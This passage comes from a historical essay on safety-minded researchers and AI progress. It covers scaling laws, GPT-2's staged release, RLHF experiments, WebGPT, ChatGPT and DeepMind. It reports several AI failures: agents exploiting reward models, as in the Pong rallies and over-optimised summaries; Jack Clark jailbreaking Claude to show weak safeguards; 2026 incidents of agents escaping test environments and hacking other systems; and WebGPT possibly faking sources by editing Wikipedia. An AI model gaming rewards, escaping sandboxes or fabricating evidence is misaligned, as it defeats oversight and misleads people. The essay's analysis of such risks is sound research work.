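That leaves Amodei, whose part in the project was to advise. It is a weaker connection than he had to GPT-3.

### Who wanted to publish it

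Ngo originally used the paper against Amodei, whom he contrasted with outsiders who had kept quiet about useful discoveries. He wrote that Amodei would not hold back even a result that sped up AI so directly. Two readers objected in the comments on *What just happened?*. One wrote that OpenAI had withheld the scaling laws for about six months, and told readers to search the source for the word "Foresight". The other had heard some years earlier, from a "well-placed source", that Amodei opposed publication. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as team leader and senior author. He withdrew the claim, but he still couldn't see how a paper would come out against the wishes of the team's leader, and he suspected that the second reader's source was being too kind to Amodei.

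The first claim comes from *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's Foresight team tested how far existing methods would go with more data and computing power. Hao reported that OpenAI hid the team's results for roughly six months because it regarded them as its main competitive advantage, and that it told employees and interns not to reveal them. The team then posted its paper in January 2020 without the usual publicity.

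This is fairly good evidence of a delay. Hao had spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews, and her article appeared only weeks after the paper, when memories were fresh. The dates also fit, since the newest web links in the training text were from October 2018, which left plenty of time to finish the main experiments by the middle of 2019. But many of her sources were anonymous, and some readers thought the article unfair. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a forum discussion from that time, one commenter called the article hostile journalism and another quoted the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati, who thought it had the tone of a hit piece without the hit. They objected to its tone and framing, but none of them disputed its account of the scaling results.

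The evidence that Amodei opposed publication is much weaker. It consists of one commenter's memory of what an unnamed person had said. The six-month delay adds little support, because OpenAI could have kept the results secret regardless of what he wanted. The claim fits his argument for keeping a lead, but it fits less well with the GPT-3 paper, which came out four months later with his name on it.

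Even if Amodei did want to keep the results secret, it matters why. Hao describes a company protecting a commercial advantage, but someone who thought OpenAI's lead was good for safety would have wanted the same secrecy, so the secrecy isn't evidence of which reason counted for more.

### A forecast or a guide to investment

A formula for AI progress could plausibly improve safety by giving people more time to prepare and, as one of Anthropic's founders argued, more reason to take the risks seriously. The paper seems to have changed minds. Ngo credits it with doing a lot to make academic researchers take the possibility of AGI seriously, and he is otherwise inclined to think well of scientists who share their results.

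However, loss is a poor guide to the things that safety researchers most need to predict. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* cautions that Kaplan's laws do not directly predict a model's scores on practical tasks. For example, GPT-3's arithmetic improved suddenly between the 13-billion-parameter version and the full model, although the parameter law gives a loss only about 18 percent lower for the full model. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the change in loss, and the same would apply to a dangerous skill.

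A builder or investor could use the paper more directly. Forecasting AI progress mainly requires knowing how loss falls with compute, but Kaplan's team also set out how large to make a model, how much text to train it on, what batch size to use and when to stop. Those details are mostly useful to people who intend to train a model.

*Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post written after GPT-3, put the model's cost at about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, and the post argued that one of them could plausibly spend $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger. The parameter law suggests that such a model would cut the loss by another 30 percent. Amodei reasoned similarly in 2023, telling Midha that the most expensive models cost about $100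 million and that the figure might approach $10 billion by 2025. He expected that increase, together with faster chips, to bring a huge gain in capabilities if the scaling laws continued to hold.

The investment case is therefore the stronger of the two. OpenAI already had the results, so publishing them mostly helped other people. Publication gave outside researchers a reason to take rapid progress seriously and showed competitors why and how to build larger models. But laboratories that followed the paper's guidance put too much of their compute into model size and too little into data, which probably reduced the benefit somewhat until DeepMind published its correction in 2022.

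## GPT-2's staged release and building models to warn policymakers

Some of the people who scaled up language models also hoped their results would warn policymakers. Officials seldom act on a danger they can only imagine, so a careful laboratory might build a worrying system early and show it to them while there is still time to prepare. The best test of this idea is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 but declined to release in full. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped plan the announcement and has since spoken openly about what he thinks it got wrong.

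### Nine months of partial releases

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it released only the smallest version and withheld the full model, the training text and the training code. It said it feared "malicious applications", including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

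In May, OpenAI adopted a policy of "staged release". It would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2, pausing after each to see how people used it, and meanwhile share the largest versions privately with outside researchers.

| 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
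| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Much of the evidence on misuse came from the outside researchers. Cornell University researchers found that 72 percent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which samples to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that the model could produce propaganda for each.

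OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable filter would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. A 95 percent accurate filter misclassifies 50,000 of every million posts.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. But the public had only had the smaller versions until then, so this was little evidence about the full one. OpenAI also pointed out that the full model was only slightly more convincing than the largest version already public. Readers rated its credibility at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for that version and 6.07 for the next smaller one. But almost any release looks safe if it is compared only with the one just before it. OpenAI's better argument was that others were already building similar models. By August, more than five groups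 had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

### The reaction

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that some suspected a publicity stunt, and that OpenAI had given selected news outlets access to a demonstration version while withholding the model. One AI publication ran an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

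MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that opinion was still divided in August. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, called the staged release a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had recreated GPT-2, said that withholding it mainly slowed work on countermeasures, because large models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay would not help much because GPT-2 was too easy to copy, but that the delay might set a precedent.

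Huyen seems to have been right on both counts. A recent graduate could rebuild the model, so it was not going to stay out of reach for long, but the Allen Institute for AI and the start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also held back larger models that year.

OpenAI later distanced itself from some of its caution, writing in a 2025 post that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that none of the caution rested on that assumption. His comments from 2019 support him, since he said in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* on the day of the announcement that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress.

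However, Clark conceded in Weights & Biases' *Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, an interview from his time at OpenAI, that the company had made a "classic error" by worrying more about later generations of the technology than about the model it had. He said he would still have released the model in stages, but after more research on bias and misuse.

### Who wanted to warn officials

Clark had covered neural networks as a reporter for Bloomberg, and he was asking officials to pay attention to AI before GPT-2 existed. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told a House subcommittee that measuring and forecasting AI progress was one of the three areas that mattered most. By 2019 he was spending perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. He told 80,000 Hours that policymakers think four or five years ahead but rarely hear a coherent account of where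 the technology is going.

In the same interview he compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers would not lead their press campaign with the leak, but OpenAI led with GPT-2's flaws because Clark knew that journalists thought such flaws got too little coverage, and he hoped for a better discussion.

This explains how OpenAI announced GPT-2, but not why it built the model. In the conversation that Anthropic released in 2024, one founder recalled using GPT-2 to write fake news in an airport in England and messaging Amodei that it "might have, like, huge policy implications". The founder seems to have discovered this use after the model already worked. The main evidence that warning people was a reason for building models remains another founder's remark about using forecasts to make others take safety seriously.

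The audience also included AI researchers. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that they would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. He addressed officials more directly after he moved to Anthropic. In 2023 he described demonstrating Claude, the company's model, to the Congressional AI Caucus. He recalled getting past the model's safeguards so that it cooperated when he asked how to make rabies airborne. He said he broke the system whenever he demonstrated it, to show how loose some of its safety measures were.

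As a reason for building a model, and not merely for being candid about one that exists, the argument needs four premises:

1. A working demonstration persuades officials when a description would not.
2. Officials who are persuaded make useful rules.
3. The demonstration does not mainly influence investors and rival laboratories.
4. The warning is worth any extra speed that the model gives to AI progress.

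### Whether demonstrations persuade officials

GPT-2 had only a modest effect in Washington. OpenAI testified to Congress in June 2019 about synthetic media, including text, but Congress had already taken up the subject. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, Clark cited a bill by Senator Ben Sasse against the harmful use of synthetic images.

ChatGPT seems to have made much more difference. In 2023 Clark reported a "huge uptick" in interest from policymakers since its launch, and Anthropic's founders recall senior officials telling them at the White House that year that the government was now paying attention. This supports the idea that people respond to working systems, but ChatGPT was a product that anyone could use, and it wasn't designed as a warning.

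### From persuasion to rules

Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, looked back at GPT-2 after five years. Every misuse OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and the harm had so far been smaller than he expected. The most disruptive use was low-grade text generated to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. He thought he and his colleagues had gone wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do, when few organisations had comparable skills. Abuse became widespread only once the tools were very easy to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment on impersonation, as it had on fake news.

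Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often foresee what it will do, but not when, at what scale, or with how much harm. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants officials to legislate based on a warning.

He had also grown wary of proposals to license AI developers, restrict large open models or pause development worldwide. He argued that governments rarely give back powers once they have them, and that drastic proposals create organised opposition. He also doubted that control was feasible. GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, according to a public estimate, and he estimated that it would have cost about $250 in 2024.

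The fall in cost is a good argument against trying to restrict a given level of capability permanently, but a weaker one against rules for the most advanced models, whose training costs had been rising. Such rules would have applied to Clark's employer, though he conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if scaling continued to work.

Clark still stood by one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should systematically monitor AI's capabilities and effects. He had already called for better measurement in 2018, so GPT-2 gave him at most a new example to support it. Amodei had his own doubts about early legislation. In his 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that laws probably work best when they formalise established good practice, and that people writing a law for a technology that does not exist yet often don't know which categories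 to use. An early warning might therefore lead officials to build expertise without enabling them to write good rules.

### Bill Gates and the rival laboratories

The best-documented case of GPT-2 changing someone's mind is the demonstration to Bill Gates. Hao reports that OpenAI's video-game player and robotic hand had not impressed Gates, who wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions about them. Some researchers wondered whether a larger model, trained on tasks that at least resembled these, might make him less hostile to the Microsoft investment. They traveled to Seattle two months after OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and Microsoft announced the deal in July.

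By Hao's account, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, already supported the deal and Gates was the one holdout, so the demonstration was not the main reason for it. Nadella recalled that Gates expected the company to burn the money (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In June 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Gates about the scale of ambition at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes Microsoft as alarmed by its rivals' progress. Nadella replied that Scott's email was a very good explanation of why he wanted to go ahead (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*).

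Fear of falling behind therefore seems to have driven the investment, while the demonstration made an influential objector less opposed to it. According to GeekWire, within six months of the deal the two companies had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led more groups to build and publish similar models than releasing it would have, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can check this, and some of those groups probably had other reasons. Either way, the announcement was useful to competitors, because OpenAI wrote in it that performance should keep improving with more compute and data. OpenAI also used it to invite people who wanted to work on cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs.

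### Whether the warning was worth it

Being open about the dangers of an existing model does little to speed up AI, apart from any copying it provokes. The wish to warn people does serious harm only if it is a reason to build the model. GPT-2's contribution to public policy was some testimony, some research on misuse and an example of cautious publication. But it also helped bring in the money for GPT-3, and Clark himself attributes the large-scale industrialisation of AI partly to "things like GPT-2". The warning alone would not have justified building it. If other people were about to build something similar, both the harm of building GPT-2 and the benefit of warning officials early were smaller.

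### Mythos Preview and the government measures of 2026

Anthropic had firmer evidence of danger in April 2026, when it restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Unlike readers of the GPT-2 announcement, selected organisations got access to the model so that they could secure their software. They had little time before 9 June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

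Governments took several steps on AI later that year, but there seems to be no documented case of a demonstration of Mythos, or any other model, causing one. On 14 September, five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, President Trump was still calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026). Two weeks later he signed an accord of voluntary commitments on AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

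A law the EU adopted in 2024 gave the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers. In December 2026, Reuters reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed incidents, not staged as warnings, in which their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

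## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

Amodei's safety team, including Christiano, first tried RLHF on simulated robots and video games in a 2017 project with Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind. Over the next five years, OpenAI adapted the method to turn text predictors into assistants, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, such as the score in a video game. Most of what people want has no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, which risks reward hacking. The paper connected this difficulty to the worry, raised by Bostrom and others, that powerful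 AI might pursue objectives that differ from ours. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither define nor demonstrate, so in the paper's method a person compares two attempts, and a neural network learns the goal from many such comparisons. Other researchers had tried versions of this before, but on much simpler problems.

Christiano saw the method as a first step towards scalable oversight. Comparisons help only if the person can tell which attempt is better, and he expected AI systems to take on work that people could not judge unaided. He planned to move on to "amplification", in which AI assistants help a person judge. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that he meant to have human feedback working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by about the end of that year. Both estimates were too optimistic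 by a factor of about 2.5. Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to move from human feedback to debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim in front of a human judge. Leike and colleagues proposed something similar to amplification in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

### How the method works

The version for language models has four steps.

1. Engineers take a pretrained model and usually train it further on good answers that people have written.
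2. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the best or ranks them.
3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

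The engineers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the last three steps.

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to people's choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. The Elo system in chess converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning in the same way.

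The loss is calculated as in pretraining, with the person's choice in place of the next token. When the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so unexpected choices change the reward model more.

In the last step, the language model is trying to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π_0(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π is the probability that the model in training writes that answer, π_0 is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the answer's score by about 0.23, which is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 10. The penalty keeps the model's answers varied. It also keeps them similar to those the reward model learned from, where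 its scores are most reliable.

OpenAI's language-model projects used PPO for this step, an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. PPO is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning, and it did as well or better on summaries and single replies.

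### The backflip and the Atari games

The 2017 experiments had no drift penalty. The agents learned from scratch, so they had no earlier skill to preserve. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each, usually within five seconds. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and mostly asked about pairs on which the models disagreed. They assumed that people would answer at random 10 percent of the time.

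They first used tasks that already had a score, and hid the score from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on about 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that could see the score. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro it beat a standard agent that could see the score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it had passed any.

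The backflip tested whether feedback could teach an agent a task that had no score. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to flip over backwards, land upright and do it again, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in under an hour. The evidence that it worked is a video. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game took about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, so feedback no longer cost much more than computing.

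Their most worrying result came from Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The agents had exploited a reward model that captured only part of the goal. Collecting new comparisons throughout training mostly prevented this, but only because people could see what was going wrong.

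### Summaries of Reddit posts

Christiano wanted to move to language straight away. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, an older type of network, but it did not look good enough to scale up. Irving started a larger team in 2018. Its first results appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which reported that a small amount of feedback could change the style of a model's writing. Summarising went less well. The models became "smart copiers" that mostly copied sentences from the original, and the labellers, who were paid to compare answers, liked copied sentences more than the researchers did.

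Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed this in the next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by training their labellers carefully, answering their questions in a shared chat room and continually checking that they agreed with the researchers. The team, led by Christiano, collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, many of them personal stories from people asking for advice. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those written by the original posters 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

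This comparison probably overstates the benefit of human feedback a little. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their score by about 5 percent. The larger model had also learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to commission an equal amount of high-quality examples, so their experiment does not establish that training on human comparisons works better than training on good examples. The feedback models did summarise news articles well, although they had never been trained to do so.

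The more important experiment for safety tested over-optimisation. The team trained a series of models against an early version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker drift penalties. As the penalties weakened, people at first liked the summaries more. Then their ratings fell while the predicted ratings kept rising, and eventually the summaries with the highest predicted ratings tended to be the ones people liked least. The drift penalty only limits this problem, by keeping the model from drifting far enough to exploit the reward model's worst mistakes.

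Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. They argued that a false statement in a summary does little harm and is easy to spot, but that more capable systems would make subtler mistakes in more important work. They also acknowledged that someone could use the same technique to make a model more manipulative.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask. Leike, who had moved to OpenAI in 2021, led the project with Ryan Lowe. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine answers to each of another 33,000. The reinforcement learning used 31,000 more prompts, all from customers. Early versions got worse at some standard tests, which the team called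 an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of the original pretraining, which was ordinary text prediction, removed most of this loss.

In the comparison that became famous, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. They still preferred the smaller model when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had the examples.

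In *What just happened?*, Ngo mistakenly says that the losing GPT-3 had been trained on example answers. Ouyang and colleagues did train such a model, with 175 billion parameters, but they used it as the baseline for scoring all the others and did not claim that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat it. The mistake matters because InstructGPT learned from example answers as well as comparisons, so its win over plain GPT-3 reflects both kinds of training. Each seems to have helped, since labellers liked GPT-3 better after training on examples, and better again after training on comparisons.

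Beth Barnes, a safety researcher who helped to hire labellers for the summarisation project, raised another objection, telling Ngo that the result was probably overfitted because OpenAI had trained the models to please its labellers and then asked labellers to judge them. Ouyang and colleagues had partly anticipated this by hiring a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by labellers outside their training data, compared with 72.4 percent for labellers in it.

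The models had therefore learned more than the tastes of 40 individuals. But the second group of labellers came from the same hiring companies, and OpenAI chose the prompts and decided what counted as a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the models to the preferences of particular labellers, researchers and customers rather than to human values in general. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

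The safety results were uneven. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic, which still counts as alignment with the user. Ouyang and colleagues had put helpfulness first during training, and thought that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

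The method also needed little compute. The final stage of training for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They considered this good news for safety, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety technique that costs little and improves the product. The same conclusion was equally useful to anyone who only wanted a better product. Ngo sees little difference between this series of papers and what a far-sighted person would have done purely to increase capabilities. That is a fair description of the engineering, but it leaves out the experiments on over-optimisation and on whose preferences the models had learned, which would have been lower priorities for such a person.

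### WebGPT

Schulman's group at OpenAI was teaching models to look things up while another group there taught them to follow instructions. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which it could use to search Bing, follow links, scroll and copy out passages. When it had collected enough, it wrote an answer with references. People first demonstrated the task by answering about 6,000 questions with the same browser, then compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

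Having the model cite sources was meant to make it more honest by addressing a weakness of human feedback. A labeller who cannot check a claim will reward whatever sounds right, and so may train the model to write plausible answers whether or not they are true. Checking a claim from scratch can take expertise and a lot of time, but checking whether a quoted passage supports it is much easier. References should therefore make the feedback more accurate and the model more truthful. Jacob Hilton, one of the project's four leaders, worried that a much more capable model trained without such checks might learn to deceive people on purpose. He thought WebGPT was useful mainly as practice for aligning later systems.

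The safety motive is unusually well documented. Nakano and colleagues thanked Christiano and Barnes for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting that they work on factual inaccuracy. They wrote this in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, so its success cannot have influenced their account. Ngo remembers the honesty argument attracting researchers including Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

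The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick one, without any reinforcement learning. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' 56 percent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answer 69 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, 75 percent of its answers were true, and 54 percent were both true and informative. Both scores were better than GPT-3's but worse than people's.

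Nakano and colleagues also described how the honesty argument could fail. A model rewarded for convincing references could learn to pick ones that persuade labellers but misrepresent the evidence. Citations also make an answer look authoritative, so readers may trust it too much. When asked whether a wish made in a dream would come true, plain GPT-3 replied that it had no comment, while WebGPT replied that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought, and cited a source. To counter selective references, Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence on both sides, as in Irving's debate proposal.

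WebGPT's developers also considered the browser a possible danger. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and reinforcement learning would reward it for doing so. WebGPT could only search and follow links, and they thought its risk was very low. But they wrote that laboratories should meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models access to the web.

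WebGPT probably made GPT-3 more truthful. It also made the model much more useful, so a company with no interest in alignment would have had good reason to fund the project.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a conversational version of WebGPT. When he left for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano, he handed the work to Schulman, and it became ChatGPT.

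As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". The question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback were already in place, and the team left out the browsing, which was unreliable. This account is second-hand, but the author lists also suggest continuity. Schulman, Hilton, Wu and Long Ouyang all worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT, and Wu and Ouyang also worked on the summarisation project.

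ChatGPT kept the parts of WebGPT that made a model pleasant to question, but without the browser it lost the references, which were meant to make feedback more accurate and were the basis of the honesty argument. Someone using ChatGPT in 2022 got a fluent answer with no sources to check, from a model trained on the judgements of people who often could not check its answers either.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it soon had more than a million users. Ngo writes that it grew faster than any earlier product and brought many billions of dollars into AI, and he considers its launch one of the events that most accelerated the field. He credits RLHF with more of ChatGPT's success than Christiano does.

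Ngo was working at OpenAI at the time but does not clearly remember whether the ChatGPT team defended the launch on safety grounds. He supposes they thought that someone else would release such a product if they did not. The most likely candidates were Anthropic, which had already built Claude but chosen not to release it, and DeepMind, where Irving was leading work on a similar assistant called Sparrow. Ngo considers the launch a "colossal coordination failure" because people who said they were motivated by alignment were doing the work at all three companies.

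## Shane Legg, Geoffrey Irving and DeepMind's turn to language models

DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, took up large language models later and more reluctantly than OpenAI. Two safety-motivated researchers played large parts in its history. Shane Legg co-founded the company in 2010, after warning that human-level AI might arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI's safety team in October 2019 and pressed his colleagues to build much bigger language models.

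### Legg's warnings and forecasts

Legg formed his view of when AGI would arrive around 2001, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He explained his reasoning to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* in 2023. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use them at scale would become increasingly valuable, so he thought people would probably find some. He also thought it should become possible during the 2020s to train a system on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected big advances to follow. He started a doctorate in AI in 2003, and his thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute, the organisation that became MIRI.

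On Halloween 2009 Legg gave a talk to about 50 people in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide, which set out a scenario for the early 2020s. Desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. But nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe for people.

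That December, Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90 percent interval from 2018 to 2036. In 2011 Legg gave a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, so his central estimate was about the same, but he now allowed for a much longer wait. He also ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He thought the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level might be 5 percent or 50 percent, and that nobody had a good estimate.

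A 2011 interview partly explains why someone with these views would help found a company to build AGI. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build it, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a thing safe without knowing what it was or how it would work. Christiano later argued against this position. Legg gave this answer a year after co-founding DeepMind, however, and this reasoning wasn't his only motive. A 2023 TIME profile described the company's founding mission as developing AGI and using it to solve humanity's problems, and described Legg as passionate about the technology.

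His forecast has changed little since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that he distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental work most people typically do, from "full AGI", which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. In 2023 he had given Patel the same odds for AGI, which he defined in much the same way as minimal AGI.

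Legg has become more hopeful about safety than he was in 2009. He told TIME there was a 70 percent chance that he and others would solve the alignment problem by 2028. He still warns about the danger, and in April 2025 he co-authored a 145-page DeepMind paper on preventing "severe harm" from AGI (Fortune, 2025).

### The safety team and the "danger team"

Legg found it hard to hire anyone for safety work. He told Patel that DeepMind's first such hire, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but would only work on it part-time because dropping capabilities work might damage his career. Legg also told Patel that DeepMind had "always" had an AGI safety group, which is somewhat overstated, since the company was founded in 2010, about three years before that hire.

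Ngo, who joined DeepMind's safety team in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that by then Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive, held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently set up two teams, one to work on the technical safety of AGI and a secretive one to build it, which some of Ngo's friends called the "danger team". Both teams took AGI far more seriously than most of DeepMind did, and both struggled to recruit. The safety team mainly hired people without a conventional machine-learning background. The AGI team consisted mostly of research engineers, because few research scientists wanted to focus on AGI.

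The AGI team trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds. For a while it was developing a huge one called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat one another. The team hoped they would become intelligent in somewhat the same way animals had. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. If he is right, Legg did more for capabilities by co-founding DeepMind than through the team he set up to build AGI.

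When Patel asked about DeepMind's overall effect, Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", then added that it was perhaps only by a bit. He didn't know whether the company had done more for capabilities or for safety.

### "Language Is Enough"

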